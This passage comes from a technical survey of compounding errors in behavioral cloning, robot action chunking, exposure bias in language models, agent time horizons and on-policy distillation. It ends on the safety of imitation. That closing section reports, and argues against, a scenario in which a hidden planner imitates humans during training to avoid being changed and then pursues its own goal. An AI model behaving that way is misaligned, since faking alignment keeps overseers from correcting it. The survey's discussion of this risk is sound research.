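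The effect of a small error depends on whether the system amplifies or shrinks it over time. Suppose a robot's hand is 1 millimeter off its path. If every step multiplies the deviation by 1.05, it reaches about 13 centimeters after 100 steps and would reach about 17 meters after 200. If every step multiplies it by 0.95, it shrinks to less than a hundredth of a millimeter after 100 steps. In this second case, even if the robot makes a new 1-millimeter error at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 2 centimeters.

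### Stability with and without a controller

Control engineers call a system *stable* if the effects of small disturbances die out. To define this exactly, run the system twice, from starting states s₁ and s₁′, with actions a₁, a₂, … in one run and a₁′, a₂′, … in the other. In the strong sense that Simchowitz and colleagues use, the system is stable if there are numbers C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

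‖sₜ₊₁ − s′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖aₖ − a′ₖ‖,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t. The first term is the effect of starting in different places, and the second is the effect of acting differently later. Both fade by a factor of ρ per step. The constant C allows a deviation to grow for a while before it fades.

A system is stable *without the controller*, or open-loop stable, if this holds when both runs follow lists of actions chosen in advance. It is stable *with the controller*, or closed-loop stable, if this holds when the controller reacts to the state at every step and the a's are disturbances added to its actions. The pole that Widrow and Smith balanced on a cart falls over without a controller but is stable with a good one.

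A controller can also make a stable system unstable. Suppose that, without control, a system multiplies any deviation by 0.95 at each step. A clone that adds a tenth of the deviation in the same direction raises that factor to 1.05, so deviations grow. If the demonstrations contain no deviations, they can't show that the clone would do this.

Ludwig (2026), in *DRAP*, estimates from recordings how strongly a robot's own dynamics magnify deviations. The method fits a linear model to short stretches of a demonstration, with a matrix A for the effect of the current state and a matrix B for the effect of the action. Its score is the largest factor by which A can stretch a small deviation, which indicates where errors may be harmful. When a policy controls the robot, small deviations evolve according to A + BJ, where J describes how the policy's action changes with the state. The score leaves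 out BJ, and Ludwig warns that even the full matrix would not prove stability, because it describes the system only close to the demonstration.

In 2022, Tu et al. and Pfrommer et al. proposed that whether errors compound depends mainly on stability. Pfrommer et al. showed that, if a system is stable with the expert in control, and the clone's action differs from the expert's by at most (1 − ρ)r/C everywhere within a tube of radius r around the expert's path, the clone never leaves the tube. Its errors inside the tube are small and their effects fade, so they never add up to enough to push it out. For example, if C = 1, ρ = 0.95, and each action moves the hand by a given distance, the hand stays within 1 millimeter of the path as long as the errors there are at most 0.05 millimeters per step.

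The clone has to be accurate throughout the tube, but the recordings cover only its center. Earlier guarantees relied on extra information from the expert or assumed knowledge of the system. In 2023, Block and colleagues instead combined a special kind of data augmentation with low-level controllers that stabilize the robot around a planned path. Simchowitz and colleagues studied what cloning can achieve from recordings alone.

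### Exponential growth in a stable system

If the clone keeps the system stable, it does worse than the expert by at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, however long the task is. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the clone can fail to keep the system stable even when the system is stable both by itself and with the expert in control.

They construct a family of problems in which the expert and the system are smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable with and without the expert. From n demonstrations, some learner can achieve an error of order εₙ on the expert's states, where εₙ shrinks as n grows. But for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, there is a problem in the family on which its expected extra cost is at least proportional to

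min{1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

L limits how quickly the policy's average action can change with the state, and M limits how quickly that rate of change can vary. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Below the ceiling of 1/(ML²), adding 100 steps to the task raises this minimum cost as much as making the prediction error 130 times larger. The result doesn't contradict the H²ε theorem, because ε in that theorem is the rate of mismatched actions, which is practically 1 here.

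A policy is simple if it chooses its action from the current state alone, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. One example is an ordinary neural network with smooth units, trained on squared error, with or without a fixed amount of random noise. The result applies to every method that learns a simple policy from recordings alone, even if the method is also given the cost function.

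### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has a state with two parts, x and y, and an action with two parts, aₓ and a_y. With one choice of constants, the systems and their experts are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + aₓ | −0.9375x + 0.375y + aₓ |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + a_y | 0.5y + a_y |
| Expert's aₓ | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
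| Expert's a_y | 0.375x | 0 |

In the demonstrations that start near the center, x is always 0. Both experts then choose aₓ = −0.375y and a_y = 0, and y halves at every step, so the recordings are identical.

A clone can learn the response to y from these recordings, but not the response to x. If it uses aₓ = kx − 0.375y, each step multiplies x by 1.25 + k in the first system and by −0.9375 + k in the second. x shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and the two multipliers are 2.1875 apart, so no k makes x shrink in both systems. The best compromise, k ≈ −0.156, makes x grow by about 9% per step in both. If the clone uses the first expert's response in the second system, x more than doubles at every step.

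Both systems are nevertheless stable without control input. In the first, a positive x pushes y down, and the negative y then pulls x back. A deviation in x roughly doubles over six steps, but by step 19 it is smaller than it was at the start. The expert's response to y cancels this pull, and the expert compensates by responding to x directly. A clone copies the response to y without learning the response to x.

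The first error in x comes from the other half of the demonstrations, which start elsewhere. In these, the expert's first action follows a complicated curve and takes the system exactly to x = 0. The clone learns the curve only approximately, so it arrives with a small nonzero x. A learner given the dynamics could avoid the problem by choosing only among policies that keep the system stable.

### Policies and data that avoid the problem

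Each restriction in the definition of a simple policy matters, as Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate with a one-variable system. Each step multiplies the variable x by, for example, either 1.1 or −1.1, and then adds the action. The learner doesn't know the sign. A smooth policy that always responds in the same way makes x grow under one of the two signs.

A policy that alternates between −1.1x and 1.1x avoids this, because one of the two cancels x exactly. If the other comes first, it makes x 2.2 times as large for one step. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the result of its first action. A policy can also choose between the two responses at random, with equal probability. After ten steps, the chance that x has not been cancelled is only 1 in 1,024, but in that case x is more than 2,600 times its original size. This randomness depends on the state, so the policy isn't simple.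 For a wider class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues still prove that errors grow, but the large errors may occur only in rare runs.

No such policy helps in general if the system is stable only when the expert controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues give another family of problems in which the extra cost is at least proportional to min{2ᴴεₙ, 1}, even if the learner's policy has memory, changes abruptly and uses any kind of randomness. Twenty steps are enough to multiply the error by a million. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, about 43 for a task of 100 steps, so it doesn't apply to very simple machines.

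More varied demonstrations can solve the problem in both cases. Suppose that at each step the expert's states are spread out in every direction instead of lying on a line. A smooth clone with a small average error on these states must also be accurate close to them, as the tube argument requires. If the system is also stable with the expert in control, the extra cost grows only in proportion to H. In the two-system example, spread-out data would include states where x is not 0 and so reveal which expert gave the demonstrations.

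Simchowitz and colleagues also trained clones on a four-dimensional version of their construction, using 8,192 demonstrations for each, and tested them for up to 32 steps. The expert keeps x at 0, so they measured error during execution by how far x strayed from 0. As they trained an ordinary network, this error rose even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies, a kind of generative model, did better than ordinary cloning. Executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further and stopped it from growing exponentially.

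Random actions did worse than the clones at first but eventually kept x smaller than any clone did. This only illustrates the system's stability, since random actions don't imitate anything. The experiment confirms that the predicted failure can occur with ordinary training, but it used a system designed to produce that failure.

### Action chunks and diffusion policies

Robot engineers had adopted both remedies for other reasons. *Action chunking* means predicting several future actions at once and executing some or all of them before taking a new observation. ACT (Zhao et al., 2023) and Diffusion Policy (Chi et al., 2023) popularized it.

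*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of actions a policy predicts from the number it executes before taking a new observation, which the paper calls the *execution horizon*. A policy might predict 15 actions at ten per second but execute only six, so it responds to new images every 0.6 seconds. Some leading systems run for as long as a second without new images. This gives the network time to compute the next chunk and makes movements smoother, but the robot reacts more slowly when something slips.

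A *diffusion policy* generates each chunk by gradually removing noise. Training mixes a recorded chunk A with varying amounts of random noise z to get αA + σz. The network learns to predict z from this mixture, the noise level and the recent observations. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise over several rounds (ten in Zeng and colleagues' experiments) to produce a usable chunk.

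Diffusion policies are usually used because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained on squared error learns the average path and hits the obstacle. A diffusion policy can choose one side. The results of Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that it may also help when the expert has only one way of doing the task. Its randomness can depend on the state, so it isn't restricted to simple policies.

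### What chunks and noise can guarantee

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking and noisy demonstrations can each prevent errors from growing exponentially. They assume that the learner sees the full state, that the expert is deterministic and reacts only to the current state, and that the system is stable with the expert in control.

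Chunking also requires the system to be stable without the controller. While the robot executes a chunk, the clone doesn't react to new deviations, so it can't magnify them, and they fade because the system is stable. The chunks must be long enough for this to happen, since a deviation in a stable system may grow before it shrinks. Chunking doesn't require changing the demonstrations. It avoids the lower bound because each action in a chunk depends on an earlier state, not the current one.

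Many robot arms plausibly meet the stability condition. The policy outputs a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. If the hand starts slightly to one side, the same target still brings it to nearly the same place, so the arm and its controller form a system that is stable without corrections from the policy. A robot that must constantly adjust its motors to stay upright is not stable in this way, and executing a long chunk of actions could make it fall.

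For systems that are stable only with the expert in control, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's commands in some demonstrations, much as DART does. The data has to change because the lower bound for these systems applies to every policy learned from ordinary demonstrations.

The noise can have the same strength in every direction and doesn't have to push the system into every possible state. Because it enters through the actions, as the clone's own errors do, it produces the kinds of deviation those errors could cause. The recordings then show how the expert corrects them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeatedly querying the expert. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the expert can recover from small disturbances.

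Their experiments agree with the theory. On an artificial system that is stable by itself, errors grew exponentially when the policy took a new observation after every action, and chunking reduced that growth. On HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, enough noise improved cloning about as much as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, plain noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DAgger's early policies reaching poor states and to DART's aggressive shaping of the noise. However, Laskey and colleagues had found that noise of equal strength in every direction did badly in their walking tests, so the result probably depends on the amount of noise and on how well the expert copes with it.

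### Do chunks work by limiting compounding errors?

In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues proposed a different main reason why robots do better when they execute long chunks. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two images, while the people they imitate remember what they have been doing. If a person pauses for ten steps to line up a part, the images hardly change, so the policy can't distinguish the first step of the pause from the tenth. A policy that uses new images to choose every action may keep pausing until time runs out, much like the cloned cars that never restarted. Executing a chunk that covers the whole pause gets the policy past it.

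They call an expert *Markovian* if its actions depend only on the current state, and *non-Markovian* if they also depend on the past. To test their explanation, they trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and operating kitchen fixtures. Each policy received two images per camera and predicted 15 actions, and they varied the execution horizon from 1 to 15.

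With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate execution horizon on all four tasks. With demonstrations from Markovian programs, success was highest at a horizon at or near 1 and generally fell as the horizon grew. When Zeng and colleagues then gave the program for the table-leg task a hidden plan, delays of up to 16 steps and a random number of repeated alignment movements, the best horizon was again intermediate.

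These comparisons support their explanation but don't fully rule out others. Demonstrations from a Markovian program may also be more uniform than human ones and easier to copy, which would reduce compounding errors. The delays and repeated movements probably made the program harder to copy in general.

### The HG-DAgger test

Zeng and colleagues therefore tried to reduce compounding errors directly with a version of HG-DAgger, in which an expert takes over when the policy starts to fail. If long chunks help mainly by limiting compounding errors, these corrections should help most at short execution horizons and move the best horizon toward 1.

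They started with policies trained on 200 table-leg demonstrations from either the Markovian or the non-Markovian program, and tested execution horizons of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. In each round, they ran a policy until it had failed 50 times. A person marked where each failed run first went wrong, and the program took over from that point and completed the task. They added 40 of these corrections to the data and retrained the policy. Each execution horizon had its own policy and corrections, so three rounds with both programs meant marking 1,500 failures.

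The corrections shifted the advantage slightly toward shorter horizons with the Markovian expert, but not noticeably with the non-Markovian one. They mostly fixed missed insertions and trouble screwing in the leg, but the robot still paused or repeated alignment movements indefinitely. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding errors matter, but much less than the expert's dependence on the past.

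The test is weaker evidence than its size suggests. With the Markovian expert, a horizon of 1 was best even before any corrections, so the best horizon had little room to shift. With the non-Markovian expert, the corrections contained the same hidden delays and repetitions as the original data, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The corrections may therefore have reduced compounding errors without fixing the other problem, or even while reinforcing it. The test also covered only one simulated task, with three rounds of corrections.

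Changing the amount of data gave a clearer result. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian expert, the best execution horizon was 4, even though there was no hidden history to infer. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, more data favored shorter horizons only slightly. These results suggest that compounding errors can make chunks useful when demonstrations are scarce. Training on noisy demonstrations improved success at some settings but didn't clearly shift the best horizon, and Zeng and colleagues don't consider it a clean test.

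### Longer memory instead of longer chunks

If missing history is the problem, showing the policy more of the past should make long chunks unnecessary. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best execution horizon was 6 for policies that saw two time steps of images, but only 1 or 2 for policies that saw 16 or 20. This is better evidence than changing the expert, because the demonstrations stayed the same.

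With 1,000 demonstrations from the non-Markovian program, the best policy with a long memory and short execution horizon succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best policy with a short memory reached 90.6% with an execution horizon of 6. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues also tested two tasks on real two-armed robots. One was to tip a single pill out of a bottle, and the other was to slide a slip of paper into a plastic bag barely larger than the paper. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

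| Time steps the policy sees | Pill: 2 actions per look | Pill: 4 | Pill: 8 | Slip: 2 actions per look | Slip: 4 | Slip: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Policies given two time steps of input did best when they executed eight actions at a time, while policies given eight time steps did best when they executed two. The pattern held in both tasks, which makes it more convincing than any single comparison. Peak success rose from 75% to 90% in the pill task and from 80% to 85% in the slip task, but these gains are within the uncertainty of 20 trials.

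A longer memory can also hurt performance. In both real tasks, the policy succeeded less often at the shortest execution horizon with 12 time steps of memory than with eight. In one simulated version of the block-pushing task, a longer memory made the policy much worse overall. Zeng and colleagues suspect causal confusion in the simulated case, the problem that had led many engineers to limit their policies to one or two images.

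### Weighing the two explanations

Zhang and colleagues have a counterexample to a purely memory-based explanation of why long chunks help. In a simulated tool-hanging task, long chunks helped even though the learner saw the full state and the expert was deterministic and Markovian. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues may have used too little data, which would fit their own result with 100 demonstrations. They also point out that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful runs can make the demonstrations depend on more than the current state. They did not repeat the tool-hanging experiment to check either suggestion.

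The experiments of Zeng and colleagues don't refute the theory of exponential growth either. The theory shows that there are stable systems on which every simple policy fails, but not that ordinary manipulation tasks are among them. The policies in the experiments also weren't simple, even when they executed one action at a time, because they were diffusion models that took two time steps as input. The good results at an execution horizon of 1 may therefore depend partly on a protection that an ordinary smooth network would lack.

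For diffusion policies trained on a few hundred human demonstrations, the evidence favors missing history as the main reason for long chunks. Compounding errors matter more when data is scarce, and could also matter more in systems that magnify a clone's mistakes more strongly than these tasks did. Zeng and colleagues report that Lazzati and colleagues, in concurrent work on policies that act on delayed observations, also found both effects and a third, which they call "implicit ensembling."

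## Long outputs from language models (2015 to 2026)

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a long answer can take thousands of decisions. In the first stage of training, the model learns, using log loss, to predict each token of human-written text from the tokens before it. When it writes, it adds each token it chooses to the text and predicts the next one from the extended text.

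Training a language model to predict the next token is behavioral cloning, as Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text.

Appending a token always has the same result, so the model faces no outside disturbances like gusts of wind. But it can't delete a wrong token and can only write a correction after it. Writers usually delete their mistakes before anyone else reads them, so the training text probably contains few corrections, just as recordings of good drivers contain few recoveries. This shortage of corrections also matters for safety when a model has begun an answer that it ought to abandon.

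### Scheduled sampling

Researchers call the mismatch *exposure bias*, because training never exposes the model to its own output. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) gave an early account of how this bias makes errors compound.

In their remedy, scheduled sampling, the model receives either the true previous word or its own guess at that word, chosen at random at each position in a training sentence. The probability of receiving the true word starts high and falls during training, much as β does in DAgger. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) describe the method as closely related to DAgger and SEARN.

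Bengio and colleagues tested it on writing captions for photographs. Both scores below measure overlap with captions that people wrote, and higher is better:

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true one | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| As above, but random words instead of the model's guesses | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's guess | 11.2 | 49.7 |

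The method also helped the team win a captioning competition in 2015. But training with random words produced part of the gain, so some of the benefit may come from noise rather than from practice on the model's own mistakes. In a second test, on sentence parsing, the method raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether this improvement came from reducing the mismatch or only from reducing overfitting.

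*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) identifies a flaw in the training targets. Suppose the training text consists of two phrases, "thank you" and "good night", in equal numbers. The program picks "thank you" and replaces the first word with the model's own guess, "good". The target for the second word is still "you", because it comes from the recorded phrase, so the model is learning to write "good you".

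If the program replaces every first word in this way, the best prediction for the second word gives "you" and "night" equal probability, whatever the first word is. If it replaces half of them, even a perfect learner with unlimited data writes a nonsensical pair a quarter of the time. Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward ignoring what it has written, which may help it get past its mistakes, but for the wrong reason. He suspects that the method did well in practice partly because its users stopped training early.

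DAgger avoids this flaw because the expert chooses an action for the state the learner actually reached. If the model had written "good", a person would give "night" as the next word. Scheduled sampling has no expert, so it trains the model on the next word of the recorded text, which someone wrote after a different word.

### Two measurements that disagree

For several years, researchers proposed remedies for exposure bias without measuring how much harm it did. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked a model trained on Wikipedia to continue the beginning of an article, which was either real or mostly written by the model. If errors accumulate, the continuations should be worse when the model wrote most of the beginning, and the gap should widen as the beginning gets longer.

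The gap was about 1% on automatic measures of quality and did not widen between 20 and 60 words. Human raters also saw a difference of about 1% in quality, and about 3% in how well the continuation fitted what came before. Shuffling the words of a real beginning lowered one quality score by roughly 6% to 10%, but the effect faded as the model generated more text. The team called this *self-recovery*. They acknowledge that their measures would show no exposure bias in a model that ignored the preceding text altogether.

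Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using passages of up to 512 tokens written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared the total error with Hε, the total without compounding, and with Ross and Bagnell's bound of H²ε. To measure errors on the model's own text, they needed an expert that could judge any state, so they used a second copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia.

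They found that the accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. Its size depended on how the program chose each token from the model's probabilities:

| Choice of token | Extra error from compounding | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 61% | 0.90 |
| Search for the most probable sequence | 70% | 0.81 |
| Random, following the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
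| Random, with flatter probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

In one example, always choosing the most probable token made GPT-2 repeat a sentence about a naval blockade again and again. The model was the same in every row, so its error on human text was also the same. The differences must come from the states that each way of choosing tokens led to.

"Almost quadratic" describes the shape of the curve, not its height. An extra error of 70% means the total error is 1.7 times what it would be without compounding, whereas the worst case for a passage of several hundred tokens would be several hundred times. By this measure, the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. The study by He and colleagues used shorter texts and drew words at random, and both choices should keep compounding low. The expert in the second study was also only another small model, so it may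 be unreliable on strange text.

Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the usual open-loop score for language models, poorly predicts this problem. The logarithm of perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the error on human text, but its correlation with the average error on the model's own text was only 0.40.

### The argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, turned this worry into a general objection to language models. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the formula from his slides. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

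P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at a per-token error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from an error, like the toy driver that never steers back to the center.

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" and said that further training could cover most of the questions people ask, but never the huge number of unusual ones. Brown University (2026) reports a talk in which he still treated the whole approach as essentially a dead end.

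Independence matters less than it seems. Let eₜ be the chance that token t takes the answer off course, given that no earlier token has. Then the probability of staying on course is exactly

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ),

whether or not the errors are independent. For this to fall exponentially, the eₜ must stay above some fixed level as the text grows. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, involve hardly any risk. If all 1,000 tokens of an answer carry a 1% risk, the chance of success is about 0.004%. If only ten of them do and the rest are safe, it is 90%.

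The formula also assumes that every error is fatal. A model that adds two numbers wrongly, notices and corrects the sum has not written a flawless text, but its final answer may be right. Miranda suggests an alternative in which the model moves between being on course and off course. If it goes wrong with probability e at each step and recovers with probability r, its chance of being on course settles at

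r/(e + r).

With e = 1% and r = 10%, this is 91% for text of any length. A *verifier*, such as a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, could make recovery likely by rejecting bad steps so that the model tries again. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas on real systems but reports no results.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Real models' errors depend on one another, which can make results worse than the formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

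Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number, even to a wrong total.

Accuracy could have declined because the conversation grew longer or because the model's earlier answers contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, so length alone could not explain the decline. They call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*. Larger models coped much better with length, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when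 all their earlier answers were correct. But increasing model size did not stop earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training itself is the cause. In human text, a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with more wrong sums, because the same careless person is writing. A model that has learned this will treat its own mistakes as evidence about the writer, which would be a correct inference if someone else had written the page. The model is like the imitator that takes its own choice of door as a sign of where the prize is.

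*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. Unlike ordinary models, the Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode were as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The second is that the models no longer see the reasoning behind their earlier answers, and they worked out each new turn without referring back to those answers. Removing earlier turns helped ordinary models too, which supports the second explanation. Telling ordinary models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

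Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once, while GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues note that success on it does not guarantee success on real work. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including online shopping.

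### How long a task can be

If e were fixed, LeCun's formula would set a limit on useful tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has measured how that limit moves. It gives *agents*, which are language models that can use tools such as a command line, tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. (It is unrelated to H, which counts steps.)

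In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, that rate would have fallen from about 18% to less than 0.1% between the two models. Success still declines with task length, but the decline now starts to matter on tasks more than 250 times longer.

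Ord (2025) asked whether the rate really is constant in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If it is, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is

ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322

times the 50% one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. The measured value was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

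*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, it would be about three times shorter. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate would imply. Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

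Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't support this conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves every 10 minutes on hard tasks and every 200 minutes on easy ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. Over the whole set, the agent's 80% horizon is about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon about 32, a ratio of 0.21, even though the failure rate is constant within every task.

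Running the same task more than once provides the missing information. If the rate is constant within tasks, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a 30-minute task as often as it succeeds once on a 60-minute task. Zhao found that five leading models in an older METR dataset succeeded twice in a row on a task more often than they succeeded once on a task twice as long. This is evidence against a rate that declines during a task. The rate could rise, or human working time could be only a loose measure of difficulty. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis of both datasets also requires assumptions that the data can't confirm.

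*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varies the number of steps directly, in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, an exponential decline fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. LeCun predicted an exponential decline, but the comparison did not include a formula that allows for recovery.

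The evidence supports a weaker claim than LeCun's. Longer tasks are harder, often exponentially so, but training has reduced the error rate so much that the formula has not set a fixed limit on useful length. The longer time horizons can't be credited to imitation alone, because developers now also train leading models by reinforcement learning, in which the models practice on their own outputs and learn from the results. Researchers had suggested this as a cure for exposure bias as early as 2015. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

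### On-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one score for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong. *On-policy distillation* provides feedback on every token. *Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to imitate another, the *teacher*, which is usually larger. In the ordinary form, the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote, so it is another case of behavioral cloning. In the on-policy form, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) present in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the student learns from its own mistakes:

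1. The student writes an answer to a question.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes, at each position, how probable it finds every possible next token.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own.
4. It adjusts the student to bring the two closer together, and the student writes new answers.

A common penalty for each token a that the student wrote is

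log p_student(a | text so far) − log p_teacher(a | text so far).

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the penalty is log 20, or about 3. If they agree, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over everything the student might write is the reverse KL divergence that researchers use to train simulated traffic, with the teacher in place of real data. Huszár argued in 2015 that minimizing this divergence was the ideal goal for a model that has to produce natural text, but impractical because nobody can calculate the true probability of a sentence. Using a teacher model avoids this problem because its probabilities are easy to calculate.

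The procedure is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. It also avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling, because if the student writes "good", the teacher indicates what should follow "good" rather than what followed a different word in the recorded text.

On-policy distillation takes more computation than ordinary distillation, mainly because the student must keep generating new answers throughout training, whereas ordinary distillation can reuse a fixed set of texts. Labels are easier to get from the teacher than from a human expert, because the teacher doesn't have to write anything and can evaluate all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass. A 500-token answer therefore gives the student 500 pieces of feedback. However, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models do not always provide.

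A teacher may also give worse guidance than DAgger's theory assumes. After a student's wrong sum, a teacher prone to self-conditioning might give a high probability to another wrong sum, and the student would then learn to follow one mistake with another. Using a reasoning model as the teacher might reduce this risk, but Sinha and colleagues did not test distillation.

By 2026, researchers were studying when on-policy distillation fails. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) examines where it helps and where it hurts, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) examines how the student learns during training. Other researchers use *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a version of the student rather than a larger model, often with extra information such as the correct answer. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) combines several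 such teachers. It cites a paper on how privileged information can bias these teachers and break self-distillation. The same problem occurs in driving when a teacher program brakes for pedestrians its student cannot see.

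## Safety of imitation in unfamiliar situations

A developer who wants an AI system to avoid disasters could train it to do what a trusted person would do. The system would share that person's restraint and their limits. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such a system a "copycat". Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." It won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to list every outcome it should avoid.

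Christiano thinks the most obvious objections have answers. The user isn't in the AI's position, but could give demonstrations in the right format by operating the AI by remote control. The user may not be skilled enough for the task, but could get help from an earlier AI, and the new system would imitate the two together.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did so would accept extinction, so a system that took control and then allowed extinction would be imitating humans very poorly. But no human has ever been able to take total control, so history can't show how much of people's restraint comes from unwillingness and how much from inability. The argument is strongest for an imitator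 whose abilities are close to those of the people it imitates.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments, one of which adapts a scenario by Hubinger and colleagues in which the network contains a planner with its own goal. The planner imitates people during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must also contain a part that predicts human behavior, and that the planner's only useful job during training is to pass on that part's predictions. Something much simpler could do this, so they expect training to gradually destroy the planner. This claim about what training favors is plausible but not proven. It applies only to pure imitation, whereas developers also train leading language models with reinforcement learning.

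### Where the guarantees stop

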